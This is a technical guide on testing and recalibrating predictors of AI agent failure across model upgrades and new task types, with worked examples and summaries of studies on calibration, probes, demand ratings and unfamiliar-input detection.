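| Predictor | Brier score, all 1,000 tasks | Brier score, 200 failures only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.113 | 0.406 |
| Alarmist | 0.650 | 0.010 |

Lerch and colleagues give a similar example with forecasts of a quantity. Each outcome is a predictable part plus random noise. The best forecast is the predictable part, and an "extremist" forecaster always adds 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the average error is 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the average error is 1.35 for the best forecast and 1.16 for the extremist.

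The same effect can make a good AI weather model look bad. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated record-breaking weather, and underestimated it more when the record was broken by a wider margin. In *Beyond the record* (2026), Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would show this pattern if judged only on records. They scored four AI systems on every eligible case in 2022, so that false alarms counted as well as missed records. The AI systems beat the European Centre's physics-based forecasts for record heat and cold at almost every range tested.

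A firm that wants to concentrate on its worst failures can have the predictor estimate the probability of a failure costing more than $10,000, and score that forecast on every task, including the thousands where nothing went wrong. The firm can also safely group tasks by forecast, for example by counting the failures among all tasks with a forecast above 0.5, because it selects those tasks without knowing their outcomes.

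## Testing a predictor on a new version of the system

The scores so far measure a predictor on one version of a system. When a developer releases a new version, the firm has to test its predictor again.

### How to run the test

The firm freezes the old predictor, including any recalibration, and draws a fresh random sample of tasks. It runs the new version on every task in the sample, even those the predictor rates as risky, because the new version may have improved most on them. It then uses one part of the sample to adjust the predictor and the other part for scoring.

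The firm compares three predictors on the scoring part: the old one unchanged, the old one recalibrated to the new version's results, and one refitted to those results from scratch. It calculates each one's skill against the new version's base rate.

Suppose a new version of the agent fails on 10 percent of 1,000 fresh tasks, down from 20 percent. Predictor A sorts the tasks into groups of the same sizes as before.

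| A's forecast | Tasks | Old version's failure rate | New version's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 30% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 80% | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 10% |

A's Brier score improves from 0.113 to 0.083, but forecasting 0.1 for every task would now score 0.090, so A's skill falls from 0.29 to 0.08. (Measured against a constant forecast of the old base rate, 0.2, its skill would appear to be 0.17.) A's AUROC is still 0.83, so it ranks tasks as well as before, but its forecasts add up to 210 failures and only 100 occur.

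The simplest correction is to multiply the odds of failure in every forecast by the same number. A factor of 0.37 makes A's forecasts average 10 percent. For example, a forecast of 0.3 has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.37 gives odds of 0.16, which is a probability of 0.16 / 1.16, or 0.14.

| Predictor | Forecasts | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base rate | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0 |
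| A unchanged | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.08 |
| A with odds multiplied by 0.37 | 0.04, 0.14, 0.36 | 0.071 | 0.21 |
| A fully recalibrated | 0.02, 0.12, 0.52 | 0.068 | 0.24 |

(To keep the arithmetic short, the example fits and scores the corrections on the same 1,000 tasks, which flatters them by about 0.01 at most.)

The single factor falls short because A's forecasts for its riskiest tasks were already too low, at 0.6 when the old version failed on 80 percent of them. If the firm had recalibrated A earlier, to 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, a single factor of 0.31 would now be enough to reach 0.24. Even full recalibration doesn't reach the skill of 0.33 that A could have had on the old version, because failures are now rarer.

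Leaving A unchanged would cost the firm more than checking nothing. Suppose again that a check costs a quarter as much as an uncaught failure. With A unchanged, the firm would still check 400 tasks, which costs as much as 100 uncaught failures, and would miss 12 failures, for a total of 112. Checking nothing would cost 100. With either correction, the firm would check only the 100 riskiest tasks, and the total would fall to 73.

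Refitting is worthwhile if the new version has changed which tasks are hard. Suppose the new version has learned to handle one kind of billing dispute, so that A's riskiest group now contains 50 tasks with a failure rate of 80 percent and 50 with a rate of 24 percent. Recalibration can't separate these two sets of tasks, but a refitted predictor that separated them would have a skill of 0.33. Its AUROC would be only 0.84, so a firm that tracked AUROC alone would hardly notice the improvement.

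### How much new data each correction needs

A single factor is easier to estimate than a separate failure rate for each group. If the firm fitted each correction to 50 new tasks, the single factor would give an average skill of about 0.18 on later tasks, and separate rates for A's three groups would give about 0.16. With 500 new tasks, the separate rates would give 0.23 and the single factor 0.20. A firm can therefore use the single factor in the first week after an upgrade and move to fuller recalibration as results come in.

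Medical researchers face the same choice when a model of patients' risks goes out of date. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* uses the single-factor method, adding a constant to the log-odds, when the outcome may have become more or less common. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compares several corrections to a model that predicts the outcome of pregnancies of unknown location. On more recent patients, the original model's Brier score was 0.172. Adjusting only the constants improved it to 0.165, logistic recalibration to 0.158 and refitting to 0.157. Adding a new measurement, the hormone progesterone, improved it to 0.150, a much larger gain than refitting gave over recalibration.

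In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed far more data to match it. Recalibration may work less well for AI systems, though. A new version can gain an ability suddenly, whereas patients usually change gradually, so the old ranking is more likely to be wrong.

### Running the new version on old tasks

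Weather services upgrade their forecasting models too, and the old model's past errors are then a poor guide to the new one's. They therefore run the new model from past dates to produce "reforecasts". Hagedorn (2008), in *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts*, explains that reforecasts have to come from the same model system as the current forecasts, so that the two are consistent. According to Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues (2019), in *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re‑forecasts proves beneficial*, the European Centre ran reforecasts twice a week, covering the previous 20 years, and used them to calibrate its forecasts.

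ECMWF also recalibrates a later stage of its forecasting with each new version of the model. One recent version changed how the model handles convection, the rising of warm air that produces showers. This made the forecasts more realistic in some respects but also changed their rainfall patterns, so the old corrections no longer fitted.

A firm can do something similar by running the new version of its agent on the old 1,000 tasks. This shows how much of the drop in the failure rate came from a better agent and how much from easier work. Suppose the old version failed on 20 percent of the old tasks, and the new version fails on 14 percent of them and 10 percent of the fresh ones. The upgrade accounts for 6 points of the drop from 20 to 10 percent, and easier work accounts for the other 4.

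However, old tasks can't replace the fresh sample. Some may be in the new model's training data, which would make the model look better than it is. Others may be impossible to repeat because they depended on a web page or customer account that has since changed.

### Tasks that only the new version fails

Rerunning old tasks also reveals "negative flips", tasks that the old version solved and the new one fails. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for them in successive versions of small open models. In the five main comparisons, the new model was 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. But on a set of short programming tasks, the new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks that the old model had solved, depending on the pair.

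An obvious guess is that the flips are tasks the old model only just managed. This was a fair guide on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test used in PredictaBoard, where low confidence in the old model picked out flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. It was a poor one on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, where the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.64. (Each HumanEval comparison had only 10 to 17 flips, so these figures are rough.)

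The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two models rated the new model's answer often helped. No signal worked best for every task and every update. Detecting flips got harder when the test included questions the old model had failed. On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC of the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both models get wrong.

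A firm could send the tasks most likely to be flips back to the old version, although this also loses some answers that only the new version gets right. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 percent of tasks. One of the three examples they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy.

### Learning from the records of many models

If models tend to fail on the same questions, a predictor trained on several of them might work on a new one from the start. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. To check first whether a model has any advantage in predicting its own results, they fine-tuned two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own correctness and each other's. The predictor received only the question in one test, as an assessor does, and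 both the question and the response in the other. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model that answers | Model that predicts | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When shown only the question, Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly. Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Qwen would, but tests on smaller models showed no consistent advantage for self-prediction. When the models were also shown the response, Qwen was better at judging whether it was correct, whichever model had written it. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5 percent of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3 percent.

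Their most prominent comparison is weaker evidence than these AUROCs. Llama and Qwen each predicted whether Llama would answer a question correctly, without seeing its response. Llama's predictions were 77.6 percent accurate and Qwen's were 78.2 percent accurate. But Llama answered about 78 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as either model.

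Models not trained for the task gave a similar result. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of each of the five small models tested, including itself, but its AUROC was lower on its own responses (0.79) than on those of the other four (0.82 to 0.84).

Xiao and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each example included the model's name, the question, the response and whether it was correct. On MMLU, this general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866 across the eight models, compared with 0.825 for predictors each trained on a single model's records. Both kinds were well calibrated, with an average ECE below 0.03. Part of the gain came from training on eight times as many examples. When both kinds were trained until they stopped improving, the AUROC gap for Llama3.1-8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

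The general predictor also worked on two models that were not in its training data.

| New model | Predictor | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | General, never saw this model | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on this model's record | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | General, never saw this model | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained on this model's record | 0.876 | 0.022 |

This result is impressive because a firm could get calibrated forecasts for a new model without grading any of its answers. But the predictor was given the responses in this test, which makes it much easier to apply to a new model. For example, a predictor that can identify Canberra as the capital of Australia can mark "Sydney" as wrong whichever model wrote it.

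Hiding the response made a large difference even for a familiar model. For Llama3.1-8B, the general predictor's AUROC was 0.890 with the full response, 0.852 with only the chosen letter and 0.781 with only the question. The single-model predictor's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.735. Removing the models' names from the general predictor that used the chosen letter lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so it relied little on information about which model had answered.

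Xiao and colleagues did not test unseen models with the response hidden, which is the case that matters to a firm deciding whether to run a new version at all. A predictor that sees only the question and an unfamiliar model name cannot tell whether the new model is strong or weak. It may still rank the questions fairly well, but its probabilities would be right only if the new model failed about as often as the old ones.

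In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that tests like these can hide a model's self-knowledge. They fitted probes to the activations of three small models reading a question, using each model's activations to predict its own success and the others'. On the full test sets, a model's own activations mostly predicted its success no better than another model's did. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems, so evidence that one would succeed was also evidence that the other would.

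On questions that only one of two models answered correctly, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5 percent better than the other model's activations for factual questions, and no better for mathematics. This comparison puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any information they hold about that model's own success favors the wrong prediction. It still shows where a predictor inherited from another model is most likely to go wrong. The old predictor will work for a new version that mostly fails on the same questions as the old version, but not for one that has learned different facts.

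### Describing a new model by 100 results

A predictor can learn about a new model from a small set of test results. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) choose about 100 reference questions and record which ones each earlier model got right. They then train a single assessor on the earlier models' results. Its inputs are a model's results on the reference questions and the features of the question being predicted. To predict a new model's performance, a user runs it on the reference questions and gives the assessor the results.

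For example, suppose earlier models that got the reference questions about leap years right also tended to get other date questions right. If the new model gets the leap-year questions right, the assessor will lower its predicted probability that the model fails the date question at the start of this guide, even though nobody has graded the model on that question.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of results. One covered 30 models from several companies. The other covered 14 OpenAI models on 37,529 reasoning questions, with every version of GPT-4 held back as a new model. When the test questions came from the same mixture as the training questions, the method did slightly worse than assessors built for each new model, but those assessors needed more than 26,000 graded answers on the reasoning questions instead of 100. The method almost always matched or beat both an assessor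 fitted only to the new model's 100 results and one that used only the earlier models' results. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods, and using more than 100 brought little improvement.

When the test questions were of a different kind from the training questions, the method's AUROC was often low, and one of the simpler assessors sometimes did better. This was probably because the method had learned patterns specific to its training questions. Even assessors built for each new model did poorly on some of these tests.

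Pacchiardi and colleagues scored their predictions only by AUROC, so they did not test calibration. The same 100 results could help with calibration if the reference questions are a random sample of the firm's work, because they then also give an estimate of the new base rate. That is enough to fit a single factor, but only roughly, since with 10 failures in 100 the 95 percent interval for the base rate is about 6 to 17 percent.

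Routers now use the same idea to handle new models without retraining. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) represents each model by its performance on a set of prompts, and *ICL-Router* (2025) gives the router a new model's results on a small set of queries. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) trains a router in many settings so that it can also adapt to new kinds of work.

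### Probes on successor models

A probe may stop working after an upgrade because it reads a model's activations, which can differ in the new version. The best evidence on this comes from probes that detect harmful requests. An upgrade doesn't change whether a request is harmful, but the new version may solve a task that the old one failed. A failure probe therefore has to work despite changes in both the activations and the outcomes.

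*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then used the same probe and threshold on an updated model. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. But in 11 of the 18, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1 percent to 15 percent.

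Four of the updates replaced one released chat model with the next, which is closest to what a firm would face. The false alarm rate hardly changed in two of them and more than doubled from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. It fell by about 95 percent from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's model. In that update, the share of harmful requests caught also fell from 74 to 37 percent, although the AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

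Shire and Kim could often repair the threshold without new labels. In the first nine comparisons, they ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A firm can't do quite the same for a failure probe, because it has to grade the new version's answers to find out which tasks now succeed.

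Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found the same pattern when moving probes from four base models to versions trained for chat or reasoning. AUROC on the main test set changed by −0.011 to +0.027. But at the probes' default threshold, the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests they flagged was 29–42 percent on the base models and 38–68 percent on the reasoning models.

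How well a probe transfers to a new version may also depend on which tokens it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that probes reading the position where the answer forms transfer only partly between a base model and its later-trained version. Failure probes usually read a token at or near that position, so their ranking may transfer less well than the ranking from the harmful-request probes, which averaged activations over many tokens.

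Refitting the probe does not guarantee an improvement either. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) fitted new probes to detect made-up answers in several models that had received light additional training. Some of these probes had a higher AUROC than the probes for the original models, and others had a lower one.

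## Testing a predictor on new kinds of task

A firm might fit a predictor to its agent's record on refunds and billing disputes, and then start giving the same agent questions about contracts. The predictor will still output probabilities for the new questions, but its scores on the earlier tasks are weak evidence that those probabilities help predict whether the agent will fail.

### Three tests of rising severity

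The easiest test uses new instances of known tasks. The firm sets aside some refund requests at random, fits the predictor to the rest, and scores it on the ones set aside. A good score is evidence that the predictor will work on next month's requests if they resemble this month's.

A harder test is to hold out whole tasks. For example, the benchmark MMLU-Pro has questions on 14 subjects, and a researcher could fit a predictor to 13 of them and test it on law. A good score would be evidence that the predictor works on a new subject from a familiar source. It would not show that the predictor can tell when an AI system will fail at real legal work, because the law questions have the same multiple-choice layout as the other 13 subjects.

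The hardest of the three tests holds out whole benchmarks, so the subject, the format and the people who wrote the questions can all be new. This comes closest to what happens when a firm gives its agent a new kind of work. However, 5,000 questions from two unseen benchmarks are a sample of only two new kinds of task.

### Demand ratings on unseen benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues ran all three tests in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which rates each instance on 18 scales of demand. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The figures below come from the 2025 version.

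Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are volume, which reflects how long a task takes, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely a model is to have met something similar in training. Ratings run from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question, and about one in 1,000 can answer a level 4 question. A separate rating, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how hard it is to be right by chance, so a question with ten options gets 90.

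GPT-4o assigned the 18 demand ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 by hand and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The weakest model got 10 percent of the instances right and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84 percent. For each model, the researchers built three assessors: a random forest that used only the 19 ratings, a random forest that used the average of standard word embeddings for the question, and a small Llama model fine-tuned on the full text. The table gives the average AUROC, with the average ECE in brackets. Both averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

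| Test | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances of known tasks | 0.84 (0.011) | 0.81 (0.032) | 0.84 (0.043) |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 (0.022) | 0.74 (0.047) | 0.79 (0.075) |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 (0.037) | 0.48 (0.114) | 0.69 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked instances as well as the ratings did, but the ratings were better calibrated. As the test got harder, the ratings also began to rank instances better than the fine-tuned model. Once GPT-4o had rated the instances, fitting a forest to the ratings took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

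The embeddings did no better than guessing on unseen benchmarks, and for GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.40, which means they ranked successes as riskier than failures more often than the reverse. Holding out benchmarks can produce such a reversal by itself. In the earlier example, one suite was easy (5 percent failures) and the other was hard (50 percent). A predictor fitted only to the hard suite might forecast 0.50 for every easy task, and one fitted only to the easy suite might forecast 0.05 for every hard task. Pooling the two sets of forecasts gives an AUROC of 0.22. The effect is much weaker with 20 benchmarks, but the pooled AUROC can still fall below 0.5 for a predictor that has no information about the held-out benchmark.

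Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why the demand ratings also did worse on unseen benchmarks. The first is that many benchmarks share few demands with the others, so holding one out can leave the assessor with few similar instances to learn from. They expect that data covering the combinations of demands more evenly would make performance on new tasks as good as on familiar ones, but they have not tested this. The second is that the data contain few instances hard enough to make the strongest models fail reliably.

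The results for individual models are consistent with the second reason. On new instances of known tasks, the average AUROC was about 0.83 for the six models that reason before answering and 0.82 for the other nine. On unseen benchmarks, it was 0.70 for the reasoning models and 0.77 for the others. Most leading models now reason before answering, so 0.70 is probably the better estimate of what a firm could expect today.

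Some of the assessor's success may not carry over to a firm's own work. A forest that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability also predicted fairly well, so part of the signal comes from how benchmarks are built, and few customers ask questions with ten answer options. The researchers also removed about 12 percent of instances because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right, and a firm can't remove its ambiguous requests.

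These AUROCs also pool different kinds of task, so a predictor can raise its score by recognising that a whole unseen benchmark is hard. Doing this without past failure rates to consult is an achievement, but it would not help a firm choose which of 500 contract questions to check.

*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft researchers, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting the results of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on new tasks. In the 2025 data, always predicting success would have been right 71 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Llama, so the predictor improves on a constant forecast by less than the 88 percent figure suggests.

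Other kinds of predictor also get worse on unseen benchmarks. This happens to the assessors in PredictaBoard and to Krsteski and Meyer's estimates of how hard tasks are for agents.

### Probes on new languages and benchmarks

Probes read the system's activations instead of the question's text, so they might pick up something more general than a benchmark's wording. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this on code in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, each wrote ten programs for every problem. The researchers then showed each model its own programs and asked it to answer, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each one was correct.

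The simplest predictor is the probability that the model gives to "Yes", which needs almost no fitting. The main alternative is a linear probe on the activations just before the verdict. Campos and colleagues fitted each probe to 1,024 programs, half of which had passed their tests.

The kind of task changed in two ways. In the first, the probe was fitted on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested on programs in another of these languages. The problems came from the same collection, but no problem appeared in both fitting and testing. In the second, the probe was fitted on either LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles from programming contests, or BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries, and tested on the other. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests.

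| Fitted on | Tested on | Qwen, probability of "Yes" | Qwen, probe | GPT-OSS, probability of "Yes" | GPT-OSS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | Same language | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| One language | Another language | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.575 |
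| BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.690 |

In a familiar language, the probe predicted failure much better than the token probability did. In a new language, its lead shrank from 0.119 to 0.035 for Qwen and from 0.163 to almost zero for GPT-OSS, and neither remaining lead was statistically significant. On a new benchmark, the probe was often worse than the token probability.

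A firm with enough results on its new tasks should compare an old predictor with one fitted to those tasks, not with the old predictor's score on the old tasks. Qwen's probe fell from 0.844 on LiveCodeBench, where it was fitted, to 0.656 on BigCodeBench. But BigCodeBench is harder for every method, and a probe fitted to it reached only 0.688, so the transfer lowered the score by about 0.03. In the other direction, the transferred probe scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, about 0.15 below the probe fitted there.

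Predictors of whether the model's own verdict was right transferred less well. The GPT-OSS probe for this had an AUROC of 0.829 on LiveCodeBench but 0.478 on BigCodeBench, and no method transferred reliably between the two benchmarks.

The scores for new languages also overstate how well the methods judge a particular program. The AUROC for predicting whether a program would pass the tests was between 0.67 and 0.81 when Campos and colleagues pooled programs for different problems, but between 0.58 and 0.64 when they compared only programs for the same problem. The methods had mostly learned to recognise problems that are hard for the model. In a familiar language, a probe that read Qwen's activations before Qwen had written any code had a pooled AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe that had access to the finished program. The earlier probe can help decide which problems need careful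 testing, but it cannot help choose the best of ten programs for the same problem.

### Probing the part of the model that produces the answer

An ordinary probe may rely on any activation that correlated with success in the data it was fitted to. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead looked for activations that cause the answer, on the theory that these should remain informative when the kind of input changes.

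In one of their five tasks, Llama 3 8B must say whether an item's price falls between two limits. A program for this task would check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. To find where the model holds the intermediate result of a check like these, the researchers copied part of the activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. If the copied part holds the result of the lower-limit check, the model's answer in the second run should change as it would if that check had come out differently.

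Their most successful predictor, counterfactual simulation, copies this part of the activations from a new prompt into several runs on prompts that the model has already answered correctly. It then checks how consistently those runs give the answer that the copied intermediate result implies. Consistent answers suggest that the model computed this result clearly, so the method predicts success. It needs no examples of wrong answers, but each prediction requires extra runs of the model.

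On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.955 and counterfactual simulation had 0.907. When the currency format changed, for instance from a dollar sign to a lira sign, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Across ten such changes to the five tasks, including typos, rephrased prompts and other languages, counterfactual simulation did best in eight.

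All ten changes left the task the same, so this tested new conditions more than new kinds of task. Huang and colleagues also gave every test set equal numbers of right and wrong answers and reported only AUROC, so their results don't show whether the forecasts would stay calibrated when the failure rate changes.

Campos and colleagues tried the same methods on code, and the benefit was much narrower. In predicting whether Qwen's verdict was right in a new programming language, a probe restricted to the causally located activations scored 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe and 0.643 for the token probability. The causal methods had no significant lead for GPT-OSS or for predicting whether the program itself was correct, and they gave no consistent advantage when the benchmark changed.

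The two studies are compatible if the method depends on the model solving old and new tasks in the same way. Comparing two prices takes the same steps in dollars and in lira, but a contest puzzle and a task that calls a software library may have few steps in common. Huang and colleagues found a similar result on MMLU, whose subjects share little beyond the multiple-choice format. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on familiar MMLU questions, while the model's token probabilities scored 0.810.

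Transfer also varies from model to model, so a firm can't assume that a probe will transfer just because a similar one did for another model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, fitted probes for correctness on each of three sets of factual questions and tested them on the other two without refitting. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes were more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the set they were fitted to and 15.2 points on the other sets. For Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the transferred probes did worse on average than this baseline. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from a stage in Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would get wrong, but the study doesn't isolate that cause.

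### A changed base rate or a lost ranking

When a predictor does badly on a new kind of task, the AI system's failure rate may have changed, or the predictor may no longer distinguish risky tasks from safe ones. Only the first problem is easy to fix.

Suppose the firm uses predictor A on 120 contract questions, chosen at random, and the agent fails on 40. A's forecasts add up to only 29 failures. That shortfall would be the same in both of these cases:

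| A's forecast | Tasks | Failures if only the base rate changed | Failures if A lost its ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 6 (10%) | 21 (33%) |
| 0.3 | 39 | 18 (46%) | 13 (33%) |
| 0.6 | 18 | 16 (89%) | 6 (33%) |
| All | 120 | 40 (33%) | 40 (33%) |

In the first case, A's AUROC is still 0.83, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.75 to 0.90. In the second, it is 0.50, with an interval of about 0.40 to 0.60. So 120 results are more than enough to distinguish the two cases. With 30 results, the intervals would be twice as wide and would overlap slightly.

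Logistic scaling, with constant *a* and slope *b*, gives the same diagnosis and also shows what to do. On A's original record, the best slope was 1.64. If only the base rate has changed, the slope stays at about 1.6 and the constant rises. If A's ranking is now no better than chance, the best slope is 0, and every forecast becomes the new base rate of 0.33.

Multiplying the odds of every forecast by 1.75 makes A's forecasts add up to 40. In the first case, this raises A's skill from 0.27 to 0.34. In the second, the correction leaves A's skill at about −0.18, and the firm would do better to forecast 0.33 for every contract question until it has a new predictor.

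The correction needs few labels. In the first case, A's skill on later questions would average roughly 0.30 if the firm estimated the factor from 20 graded questions, and about 0.32 if it used 50. A firm could therefore correct the base rate after grading a few dozen questions, but it should grade about a hundred before trusting the ranking.

Many real cases fall between these two. An AUROC of 0.65 might mean that the predictor has lost some of its ability to rank inputs, or that the new tasks are so alike that no predictor could rank them well. The firm can find out which is true by fitting a new predictor to the new tasks, as Campos and colleagues did on BigCodeBench, but that usually takes hundreds of results. Campos and colleagues leave open whether a few labels from the new setting would be enough to adapt a probe.

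### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

The firm can also look for unfamiliar tasks before grading any of them. The usual way is to measure how far each new task lies from the tasks in the fitting data, using the same features as the predictor. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026), a study of models that predict the effects of altering genes, defines two such distances. One is the average distance to the five most similar examples in the fitting data. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured from the centre of the fitting data and gives less weight to differences in directions where those data vary a lot.

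Demand ratings work well for this because people can read them and see which demands make a task unusual, which an embedding would not show. Zhou and colleagues measured the average squared distance from each instance to its ten nearest neighbours, and used small distances to find near-duplicates they could drop from their collection. A firm could use large distances to find tasks with no close precedent. If a contract question differs from each of its ten nearest neighbours by two levels on one scale and one level on another, its average squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5.

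To set a threshold, the firm can measure the same distance for familiar tasks that it left out of the fitting data, and flag any input farther away than 95 percent of them. If the threshold flags 5 percent of new refund requests but 40 percent of contract questions, the fitting data contained few examples similar to the contract questions.

A forecast can be right even when the distance is large. A familiar problem in a new programming language may register as very different on a probe but be no harder for the agent. A small distance can also mislead, for example if a contract question reads like a refund request but depends on a document that the agent can't open. The firm can check whether its measure is useful by leaving out one known kind of task at a time, refitting the predictor and comparing the skill of its forecasts on near and distant tasks.

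Random forests need one more check because they can't extrapolate. If no task in the fitting data demanded more than level 4 in logical reasoning, the forest will treat a level 5 task like a level 4 task and will probably underestimate the chance of failure. The firm can catch such cases by flagging any rating outside the range of the fitting data.

Until it has results for the flagged tasks, the firm can treat them like tasks with a high failure probability. It should also grade some unflagged tasks from the new kind of work, since the distance measure may have missed what makes them different.
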